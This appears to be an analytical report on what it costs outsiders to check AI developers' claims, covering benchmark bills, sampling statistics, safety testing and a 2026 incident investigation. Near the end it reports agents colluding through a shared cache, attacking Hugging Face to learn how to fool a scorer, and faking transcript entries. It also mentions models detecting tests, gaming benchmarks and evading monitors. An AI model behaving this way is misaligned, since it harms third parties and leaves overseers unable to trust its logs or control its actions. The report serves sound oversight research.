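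Costs rise with the number of runs a check needs. As in the earlier example, finding a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 runs. If each run is a chat answer of 1,000 tokens, the total is 30 million tokens, or $1,500 at Astra's price. If each run is a rollout (one complete attempt by an agent at a task) of a million tokens, the total is 30 billion tokens, or $1.5 million. Even so, those 30 billion tokens would take only 1/1,500 of the compute for a training run on 15 trillion tokens.

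### Whether the cost of inference will last

Ord argues that inference costs will persist. Reinforcement learning helps models largely by teaching them to use longer outputs well. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but the longer outputs cost money every time the model is used. Ord also estimates that developers need about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to get the improvement that 100 times as much inference would give, so they will tend to rely on inference for further gains.

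Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) accepts much of this, including that harder tasks often need more steps and that the first users will pay a lot for them. But it argues that the price of any fixed level of ability then falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. Developers train small models to imitate large ones, teach models to reason more briefly, and find cheaper ways to run them, while chips improve. At the fastest of these rates, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that.

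Epoch AI's example comes from FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Token use fell about ninefold, but the cost fell only about threefold because GPT-5.2 was more expensive per token. Over eight months, that is equivalent to a fall of about five times a year, at the bottom of Epoch AI's range. Epoch AI adds that small models trained to imitate large ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses, so the benchmark may overstate the fall. It also questions Ord's figure of 10,000, which Ord estimated from the slopes of a few charts, one of which has no numbers on its horizontal axis.

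*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured both trends. It combined old price lists with records of how many tokens models used on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025 to estimate how the price of reaching a given score changed. Among the models that offered the best value, that price fell by a factor of about 5 a year on science questions and about 12 on competition mathematics. The estimate for software engineering was also about 5, but it came from only 13 data points, too few to rule out that the price did not fall at all. Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, an estimate based on a handful of record-setting models.

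So Ord and Epoch AI can both be right, since the price of a given level of ability falls while the price of the best ability rises. The verifier of a frontier model mostly faces the rising price. A customer can wait and switch to a cheaper model that does the same job equally well, but someone checking a claim about a particular model has to run that model. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in their data of a developer changing the price of an existing proprietary model. Waiting a year would therefore save the verifier little, and the developer might have replaced the model by then.

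Falling prices help verify claims about what AI in general can do, because any model that performs the task is evidence. They also help a verifier who uses a cheap model to grade answers or search transcripts for problems. Anyone can run an open-weight model on newer, cheaper chips without waiting for its developer to cut prices.

### A small share of one budget and a large share of another

The ratio T/(3D) compares the compute needed for a check with the compute used for training. Whether an outsider can carry out the check depends on how much compute the outsider can get (R), which isn't in the ratio. A check that needs a tiny fraction of the developer's training compute may still require far more compute (V) than R.

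According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. The $1.5 million search for rare behaviour would be 0.003% of that, but five times the entire grant of a research group with $300,000. Many academics have no budget for cloud computing and can't afford even the $2,800 test.

The two measures can also move in opposite directions. If the compute for training grows tenfold and the compute for a thorough test grows fivefold, the test's cost as a share of the training cost falls by half, which makes the counter-case look stronger. But the verifier's bill still grows fivefold unless the price of compute falls.

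Outsiders therefore do not need a developer's resources to test its models, and a developer or a government could easily pay for a great deal of testing. But the people who want to run the tests may still be unable to afford them.

### Results that carry their own proof

A machine-checked proof avoids this problem. The group of agents that found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof produced about 130 billion output tokens, according to OpenAI. At the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model than the one OpenAI used, that many tokens would cost $6.5 million. An outsider can check whether the theorem is true without generating any of them. The Lean files are public, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier–Stokes proof* notes, and checking them takes two commands, one to download the supporting library and one to build the proofs.

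The search for a proof includes every dead end, while Lean checks only the finished argument. Someone must first write that argument in a form Lean can read, which was extremely tedious until very recently, according to *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026). OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra wrote and verified the Lean version in 17 hours. The developer therefore takes on most of the work of verification, and AI has greatly reduced that work.

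The Lean check gives mathematicians confidence that the result is correct, Quanta Magazine reports. Some checking still falls to people. Rute (2025), writing in the Lean community's online chat, warns that proofs by amateurs and AI systems often fail to compile and may also depend on added axioms. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so an author who adds a convenient one can prove almost anything. A careful checker therefore lists the axioms and then reads the theorem to see what has been proved. OpenAI's theorem concerns a fluid that starts at rest and moves under a smooth outside force. That is enough for two of the four statements in the official version of the problem, but it does not show whether a fluid can break down with no outside force.

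Few claims about AI models come in this form, although cryptographers are developing proofs that a computer carried out a particular computation on a model. The Lean proof doesn't help check the 88-hour figure or OpenAI's other claims about how its system found it.

By OpenAI's own account, its staff made several important decisions, although Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* describes the agents as working "largely autonomously". Staff gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, some looking for a proof that fluids stay smooth and others for a proof that they can break down. After another group solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, staff judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from other problems and gave them the Euler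 solution. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had this kind of guidance.

How much that guidance contributed depends on what was in the prompts. A hint about which approach will work would contribute more than an instruction to try several. OpenAI says it offered to show all its prompts to Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had been working on related problems. Reading prompts takes expertise and access but hardly any compute.

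The cost is similarly hard to confirm from outside. OpenAI executives told reporters that solving the problem had cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The company's figures are at least consistent with each other, since 130 billion tokens from 10,000 agents over 88 hours is about 41 tokens per second for each agent, a plausible speed for a large model. But the figures all come from OpenAI, and the total depends on what it includes. OpenAI's agents used about 300 billion output tokens across all the problems they attempted, which Willison's calculation puts at $15 million. The 130 billion excludes the separate effort that produced the Euler solution, which took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours. Neither total includes the cost of training the model.

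The origin of the idea has caused the most argument. Scientific American traces one approach to the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster took it up about a year before OpenAI's announcement, working with Alpöge and using Anthropic's models. On August 15, they used the approach to show that the Euler equations can break down. OpenAI says it began its effort on September 1, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which include Navier–Stokes. It denies having seen the pair's unpublished work and says its proofs differ significantly from theirs.

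Mathematicians can compare the published proofs and judge how similar the methods are. But similar methods could have several causes, for example leaked work, independent discovery or use of the same earlier papers. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they may have found Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published work there. OpenAI's logs could show which pages the agents opened.

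## The cost of testing what a model can do

Without a proof to check, an outsider who doubts a claimed ability has to pay for tests, and prices vary widely. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), a study of how eight language models make rule-based decisions, used 16,564 short calls to the models and cost $5.35, or about a thirtieth of a cent per call. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran 21,730 attempts by AI agents and spent about $40,000, or about $1.84 per attempt.

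### What goes into the bill

The cost of testing one model is roughly a product:

cost = tasks × runs per task × (tokens per run × price per token + machine time + grading)

Machine time is the cost of renting any computers the agent works on. Testing several scaffolds multiplies the total cost again. A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools and instructions and lets it act as an agent.

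Tokens per run have grown the most. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) tested 30 models on 42 kinds of task, such as answering questions and summarising news. It used 12.2 billion tokens over 17.4 million queries, or about 700 tokens per query. API fees came to $38,001, and the open models took about 19,500 GPU-hours. The agents on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard used about 2.5 billion tokens, but that was 115,000 per attempt, roughly 165 times as many as a HELM query.

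The price per token can also rise. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports what Artificial Analysis, an organisation that compares models, paid to run seven benchmarks on models available in early 2025. Testing GPT-4o, which answers directly, produced about 5.5 million tokens and cost $109. Testing o1, a reasoning model, produced more than 44 million tokens and cost $2,767. So o1 used eight times as many tokens, and each token cost about three times as much.

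In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) published the average cost per task across its main set of benchmarks. The average was $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, $0.99 for GPT-5.5, $1.78 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $3.25 for Claude Fable 5, the most expensive model tested. In the same update, Artificial Analysis dropped a benchmark that no longer separated the leading models and raised the number of turns an agent may take in its most heavily weighted test from 100 to 250. Testers keep having to make changes like these because, once the best models all pass a short, cheap test, only longer ones can show which is better.

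Per-token prices are a poor guide to the total cost of testing a model. OpenAI charges 2.5 times as much per token for GPT-6 Astra as for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) found that Astra matched Fable 5.1's score at about 40% of the cost per task. A tester therefore has to try a model on a few tasks before budgeting for the rest.

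The choice of scaffold affects both the cost of a test and its result. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. With a simple scaffold that let agents stop early, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% and o1 scored 13.2%. With another that kept them working until time ran out and prompted them to proceed in small steps, Claude fell to 16.1% and o1 rose to 24.4%. An evaluator who could afford to test only one scaffold would not have seen that the models' ranking depended on it.

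Grading used to be almost free because a program could check multiple-choice answers against a key. It still is for software tasks that come with automatic tests. But human experts took tens of hours to grade a single PaperBench attempt, so *PaperBench* (Starace et al.) used a language model for most of the grading. It measured each judge's agreement with human graders on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing scored 0.49. GPT-4o-mini cost $8 a paper and scored 0.59, only slightly better than guessing. o3-mini cost $66 and scored 0.83, while o1 cost $830, more than 12 times as much, and scored just 0.01 higher. Prices also vary widely for judging video. In *PlaylistEval* (2026), one pass over 630 pairs cost $1.69 with a small open-weight judge and $82.21 with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

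Testers also need to read the agents' logs, since an agent may reach a correct answer through a shortcut. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search transcripts and found eight cases in which an agent had located a benchmark's answers online. They also discovered that the official scaffold for one benchmark contained examples from the test itself. They had already spent about $1,000 on runs with that scaffold and had to discard the results.

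### Measured bills

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard covers nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. Kapoor and colleagues analysed 142 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. They left out Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, a test of 300 tasks on live websites, because they estimated that those runs would cost about $20,000. Testing that one model on that one benchmark would have raised the cost of the whole project by half.

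PaperBench costs more per attempt. Each agent gets a computer with one GPU and up to 12 hours per paper. Starace and colleagues estimate that o1 used $400 of API calls per paper, or $8,000 for all 20. Grading with o3-mini adds $1,320, so one pass costs $9,320 before GPU time. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (Hugging Face, 2026) puts the total at about $9,500. For their main results, Starace and colleagues ran every model three times on every paper.

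Some tests cost even more relative to what they test, because they involve training. The Well is a collection of 16 physics and biology datasets that researchers use to compare designs for models that simulate things like fluid flow and exploding stars. Each design must be trained before it can be scored. According to Hugging Face, the protocol allows 12 hours on one H100 chip for each training run and tries five learning rates (the learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model). Evaluating one new design therefore takes 16 × 5 = 80 training runs, or 960 chip-hours. At $2.50 an hour, a single training run costs $30 and the full evaluation costs $2,400.

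This reverses the usual relation between the costs of training and testing, but only for claims about a design rather than a finished model. The 80 runs test a design, using small models. Checking a frontier developer's claim that a new training method works better than an old one might also take many training runs.

Hugging Face collected costs for these and other tests. Ranges run from the cheapest to the most expensive model or agent tested.

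| Test | One evaluation covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| HELM (2022) | One model, 42 kinds of task | $85–$10,926 in API fees, or 540–4,200 GPU-hours |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | One agent, 50 software problems | $4–$1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | One agent, 300 web tasks | $5–$1,610 |
| GAIA | One agent, questions that need web research | $7.80–$2,829 |
| The Well | One model design, 80 training runs | About $2,400 |
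| MLE-Bench | One agent, 75 data-science competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | One agent, 20 papers | About $9,500 |

Most of these figures come from models released in 2025 or earlier. They also cover one run per task, which is often too few to show whether a claim is true.

### Sampling error

Kapoor and colleagues ran most of their combinations only once because repeats would have cost too much. If a model passes tasks of a certain kind with probability p, and a tester tries it on n of them chosen independently, the standard error of the measured pass rate (its typical distance from p) is √(p(1−p)/n).

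SWE-bench Verified Mini has 50 tasks. If a model passes half of them, the standard error of its score is √(0.25/50), or about 7 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from roughly 36% to 64%, so the same score could come from a much weaker or a much stronger model. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many.

Comparing two models takes more runs, since both scores have errors. If a tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of runs needed for each model is about

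n = 7.85 × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₁−p₂)²

The tester needs about 350 runs per model to tell a score of 60% from 70%, and about 9,300 to tell 60% from 62%. At the leaderboard's average of $1.84 per attempt, 9,300 runs cost roughly $17,000. Giving both models the same tasks reduces the number of runs needed, because the tester can ignore every task on which the models agree. If they disagree on 20% of tasks, about 3,900 tasks are enough to tell 60% from 62%.

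Thousands of runs are affordable when the questions are short and the models are small. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) tested 20 models on four sets of 30 mathematics questions, running each question 80 times per model. Each model's 9,600 runs took an average of 372 GPU-hours, which would cost $930 at $2.50 per GPU-hour.

However, those 9,600 runs cover only 120 different questions. Repeating a question reduces the error from a model's inconsistency, but not the error from which questions the tester happened to choose. Repetition also helps less when a model is more consistent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. The outcome varied from run to run only on the remaining third.

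Suppose a model behaves like this on a 50-task benchmark, and its success rates on the variable tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. If the claim is about those exact 50 tasks, running each task once gives a standard error of about 3.3 points, and running each eight times reduces it to 1.2. If the claim is about tasks of that kind in general, eight runs reduce the error only from 7.1 points to 6.3. It would be far better to spend the money for the seven extra runs on 350 new tasks. But somebody has to write those tasks, and the grading scheme for a single paper in PaperBench took several weeks.

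Repeated runs matter most when the claim is about reliability. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, Hugging Face notes that success can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent must succeed on all eight of eight runs. If every task had an independent 60% chance of success on each run, only 1.7% would pass all eight. So the agent succeeds consistently on some tasks and only some of the time on others, and one run isn't enough to tell them apart. Running the whole leaderboard eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000, and running PaperBench eight times would cost about $75,000 for one agent. Ruling out a rare failure can take many more runs.

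METR usually runs each task six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs per model. In principle the runs take a day, but crashes, repairs and checks for cheating extend the work to at least one or two weeks.

### Which tests can be made shorter

A tester can sometimes get nearly the same result from a small part of a test. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) repeatedly drew smaller random sets of questions from HELM's published results for 37 models and compared the resulting rankings with the original. They also designed a procedure that tests a new model roughly at first, and more thoroughly only if it seems to belong near the top. This procedure used up to 200 times less computation and changed the ranking only slightly.

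HELM could shrink so much because it had far more questions than it needed. Its core set contains about 65,000 examples. Treated as a single pool, they give a standard error of 0.2 percentage points at a pass rate of 50%. With a hundredth as many, the error is 2 points, still small enough to separate models several places apart in the ranking. But removing whole kinds of task worked badly because models have different strengths, so the ranking depended on which kinds were left.

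This saving is less useful for verification than it sounds. Perlitz and colleagues found that models next to each other in the ranking often swapped places even on the full test. A shorter test can therefore preserve the ranking partly because the full test could not reliably separate closely ranked models either. Verifiers also usually want a model's score rather than its rank, but short tests can estimate that too. Hugging Face reports that tinyBenchmarks estimates scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 100 questions instead of 14,000, with an error of about 2%. It uses earlier models' answers to work out how hard each question is and which questions best predict results on the rest.

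Agent tests start with far fewer tasks. SWE-bench Verified Mini has only 50, so it cannot be cut a hundredfold. The best method Hugging Face found reduces the number of tasks by a factor of 2 to 3.5 by keeping only those that between 30% and 70% of earlier attempts had passed. Dropping tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails has little effect on the ranking, because they do little to separate better agents from worse ones. Cutting further is hard because results vary from one attempt to the next, and a few lucky runs can change the ranking.

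The filter also creates a problem for checking claims about new abilities. If a developer says its model can do something no earlier model could, the relevant tasks are the ones earlier models always failed, and the filter removes those tasks.

Testers can hardly shorten tests that involve training, because each item is a complete training run. RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems, has only seven environments, but an agent may spend eight hours in each, using up to six H100 chips. Testers can save money by measuring less, but the cheaper test may not measure the same thing. Starace and colleagues offer a version of PaperBench that grades the agents' code without running it, which roughly halves the cost of the agents' work and reduces the cost of grading to $10 a paper. But o1's scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48, so the cheaper version doesn't predict results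 on the full one well.

### Whether more spending buys a better score

The size of these bills would matter much less if cheap tests gave the same answers as expensive ones, and Kapoor and colleagues found some evidence that they do. The most expensive run was among those with the best accuracy for their cost on only one of their nine benchmarks. Setting a model to reason more gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. On Online Mind2Web, one combination of model and scaffold cost $171 and scored two points higher than another that cost $1,577.

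The comparison of reasoning settings is weaker evidence than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but the count of 21 out of 36 comparisons includes ties. If extra reasoning made no difference and ties were rare, chance alone would produce a count of about 18, give or take three. For the Anthropic models, "high" reasoning also meant only 4,096 tokens, which is very little by current standards. On six of the nine benchmarks, runs that used more tokens tended to be more accurate.

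The Online Mind2Web result involved two different models in two scaffolds, so it doesn't show what happens when a tester spends more on the same combination. With 300 tasks, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 4 points, so the two-point gap could easily be luck. The ninefold difference in cost is much clearer, and it shows that a tester can waste a lot of money on a badly chosen combination. That is a good reason to compare several combinations on a small sample first.

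Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored within a point of Claude Fable 5 at about a third of the cost, but the lower cost doesn't help a verifier who has to test Fable.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has studied the question more directly. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark. They ran every task ten times. The models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in half the attempts they received feedback on whether each answer was correct. The table compares the models' scores at a typical published token budget with their scores at the larger budget.

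| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

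Extra spending is therefore important on some tests and worthless on others. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that it helps when the model can use the extra tokens productively, such as by searching for a solution or checking its work. A model that lacks a piece of medical knowledge gains little from thinking for longer. Extra time also does little for a model that can't organise its work. On PaperBench, o1 made most of its progress in the first hour of a 36-hour run.

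The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. The scoring also partly rewarded guessing, because an attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points when they were told whether each answer was right, but 8.3 when they were not. The higher figure is a better guide to work where a model can check its own answers, such as writing code that must pass a test.

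Hacking is one such kind of work, and even the larger budgets were too small for it. On 71 exercises in which an agent must break into a system and find a hidden string, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt. Five attempts at each exercise could use up to 17.75 billion tokens, which would cost $284,000 for one model at the leaderboard's average of $16 per million. The actual bill would be lower, because successful attempts stop early and developers charge much less for text the model has already read. But even a quarter of the full amount, $71,000, is more than most academic groups could spend on a single test.

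Newer models also make better use of large token budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in the study stopped improving fairly early as the budget grew, while the later ones generally continued to improve. A tester who keeps last year's token limit may therefore underestimate this year's model and conclude that progress has slowed.

### Ability as a function of spending

If a model's score depends on how much the tester spends, a single number doesn't fully describe its ability. In a July 2026 note, METR instead treats the score as a function, s(x), where x is the money, tokens or time spent. A score at any reasonable budget is enough if the curve flattens early, but if it keeps rising, the score mostly reflects how much the tester spent.

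METR lists several ways to summarise a rising curve and generally avoids recommending one. A tester can report the score at the point where further spending stops helping much, but some curves have no such point within an affordable range. The tester can instead fix a score and report what it costs to reach it, which works only if the model can reach it. The tester can also report the expenditure horizon, which is the largest budget at which the agent still does at least as well as a human given the same amount. PaperBench gives a rough example, in hours rather than dollars. On four of the papers, o1 at first led people with doctoral training in machine learning, but they overtook it after about 24 hours of work, so its horizon on those papers was about a day.

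Testers sometimes set low token limits on purpose. METR cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, the models succeeded so often that the institute could no longer calculate how they compared. A low limit is useful for ranking models, but it makes the scores a poor guide to what a determined user could get the models to do.

As long as a score counts the best answer found so far, more spending can only raise it, so a cheap test gives a lower limit on what the model can do. A verifier with little money can confirm that a model can solve a problem by seeing it succeed once, but failures in cheap tests are weak evidence that it cannot do something dangerous. Small budgets are therefore least useful for checking reassuring claims like this, which the public has most reason to want checked.

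Developers could make cheap tests more informative by publishing scores across a range of token budgets. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators do this and compare models at equal budgets. An outsider who could afford only 1 million tokens per attempt could then compare their result with the developer's score at 1 million. If the scores differed, the outsider would have a reason to doubt the developer's other scores. Even if they matched, the scores at larger budgets would remain unchecked. The developer would also need to disclose the scaffold and what it told the agent about its budget. As METR points out, an agent told it has a week may approach a task differently from one told it has a day, so the first day of a long run is not the same test as a one-day run.

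## The cost of checking safety claims and investigating incidents

One success is enough to confirm that a model can do something, but showing that it rarely does something takes far more runs, because each run without a failure adds only a little evidence. If a model solves a certain kind of problem one time in ten, a tester who makes 29 attempts has a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Even at $400 an attempt, the price of o1's API calls for one PaperBench paper, those attempts would cost $11,600. The developer can reduce the cost further by sharing a prompt that works, but it has nothing similar to share when it claims that a failure almost never happens.

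### The rule of three

The need for 30,000 runs to catch a 1-in-10,000 behaviour follows from a general rule. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees none can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would have made such a clean result less than 5% likely. The limit is the p at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

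p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table shows the cost at $1.84 a run, the average on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and at $400 a run.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Cost at $1.84 a run | Cost at $400 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $550 | $120,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $55,000 | $12 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | $5.5 million | $1.2 billion |

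How low the failure rate needs to be depends on how much people use the model. If it carries out 10 million tasks a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means 1,000 failures a day.

These are minimum costs, because a single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The tester then needs about 47,000 runs instead of 30,000 to support a claim of 1 in 10,000. This can easily happen even when the claim is true. A model that fails once in 100,000 runs, a tenth of the claimed rate, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 runs.

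### What the runs have to be like

Independent test runs are hard to get because repeating a scenario, like repeating a benchmark question, may add little new evidence. If a tester runs 300 scenarios 100 times each and sees no failures, the tester may be able to conclude only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100, despite having paid for 30,000 runs.

The rule also assumes that the test resembles real use. Some models can detect tests and may behave better in them, and extra runs do not correct for that. Training can cause a similar problem. Developers report results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as intended, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the benchmarks.

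Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, also thinks that much of the talk about "verifying" safety is premature. Companies do not make structured, standardised claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A tester could therefore spend $12 million on clean runs and still measure the wrong behaviour.

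### Looking for failures on purpose

Testers can save a lot of money by looking where failures are most likely. Suppose all of a model's failures occur in 1% of situations, and it fails once in 100 runs there, so its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure, a tester needs 30,000 runs if they sample situations at random, but only 300 if they test just the risky ones. Those 300 runs cost $550 or $120,000 at the two prices in the table.

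The saving is less certain when the search finds no failures. After 300 runs without a failure in the risky situations, the tester knows that these situations probably add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the overall failure rate, but has no evidence about the other 99% of situations. To limit the overall rate, the tester must either assume that the model never fails in those other situations or run more tests there.

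In an automated audit, AI does much of this search. One model, the auditor, invents a situation and simulates the user and any tools. The model being tested responds, often over many turns, and another model reads the conversation and judges whether anything went wrong. The auditor can then try variations on the situations that came closest to a failure.

If the auditor and the judge each use as many tokens as the model being tested, at similar prices, the cost per run triples. The audit still finds a failure more cheaply than random testing if the auditor's situations produce failures more than three times as often. But an auditor that pushes the model hard enough may produce failures that no real user would encounter, so its results don't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use.

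Developers may also claim that their monitoring would catch a misbehaving agent. Outsiders can check this by trying to get misbehaviour past the monitors. METR's *Updates* page describes a three-week exercise in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. Earlier in 2026, a METR employee had spent three weeks on some of Anthropic's systems and also found several. One reliable way around a monitor refutes the claim that it would catch a determined agent, so this check depends more on skilled people than on many runs.

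### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

METR has published unusually detailed information about the investigation of one incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve a string called a flag. Hundreds of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

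OpenAI had the logs and plenty of compute, but it took more than a week to realise that its own agents had hacked Hugging Face. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the attack peaked between July 11 and 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An internal monitoring tool raised an alert on July 19, and the company found evidence of its agents' role on July 20.

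Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research then examined what the agents had done and why. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that OpenAI had meant its tens of thousands of agents to work alone. But the agents installed software from a shared repository, and some noticed they could leave one another messages in its cache. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. They handed out assignments, and some volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their chances on their own tasks.

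Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. ExploitGym estimates that this flaw affects 30–40% of its target programs. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, hoping to find records of other runs that would reveal how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the transcript check that the agents were worried about.

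OpenAI first said that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues concluded that learning how to fool the scorer was probably the more important motive, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution. Wijk's team could tell this only because OpenAI showed them the agents' reasoning as well as their actions.

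An ordinary safety test might have missed the behaviour. A tester could run 30,000 agents one at a time, each in a sealed environment with a solvable task, see no attacks and conclude that the rate was below 1 in 10,000. In the real incident, agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found one another. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours before the attack then joined in. Because the 700 attackers influenced one another, they can't be counted as 700 independent failures.

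### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They had agreed with the company on seven questions about the period from June 26 to July 13, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether the agents concealed their actions. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

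Their conclusions changed as OpenAI supplied more data and raised the limit on how many tokens they could use each minute.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Tokens allowed per minute | State of the investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then about 285 | 40 million | Too little time and data for confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | 180 million | Main types of message identified; most of the agents' activity missing |
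| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | 400 million | Messages traced to their authors; tampering with transcripts discovered |

A report based on the first visit alone would have missed the tampering. Some agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 of the 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, contained faked entries of this kind. The investigators found only small tests of the technique, but they could not rule out more skilful tampering that left no trace.

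The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but they accepted free API credits and estimate that they used about $400,000 worth. That is about $67,000 a day, $22,000 per person-day at the company, or $300 per transcript.

The bill was so high because most transcripts ran to millions of tokens and the investigators searched them repeatedly. If the average transcript had 5 million tokens, one pass through all 1,300 would use 6.5 billion. The investigators ran 12 searches that covered the full set. A low rate limit can prevent a check like this even when the tokens are free. Twelve passes of that size would take about 33 hours at the original limit of 40 million tokens a minute, which is most of a two-day visit, but just over three hours at 400 million.

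The transcripts did not record when each action took place, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the times within its time and compute constraints. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time. When they tested this method on about 139,000 known times, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was around nine hours.

The investigators also checked whether they had the right transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an AI agent search for the author of each. It identified the author or likely author of 99. With one failure in 100, the 4.7/n bound implies that agents outside the dataset probably wrote less than 4.7% of the messages. This fits the investigators' conclusion that the agents in their dataset wrote well over 95% of them. A similar test during the second visit had shown that the earlier 285 transcripts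 contained only a minority of the relevant activity.

### Using models to read transcripts

Three people could not read billions of tokens, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. For each search, the investigators described a type of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to warn a human. Sol went through the transcripts in sections, listed the entries that matched, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Agents running on Sol then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others, returned to the transcripts for context, and reported what they found. The investigators read these reports and checked what they could by hand.

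The search of 1,300 very long transcripts for agents that thought of warning a human returned ten hits. Only three to six were genuine, and none of those agents tried to warn anyone. This is useful evidence, but its strength depends on how many cases Sol missed.

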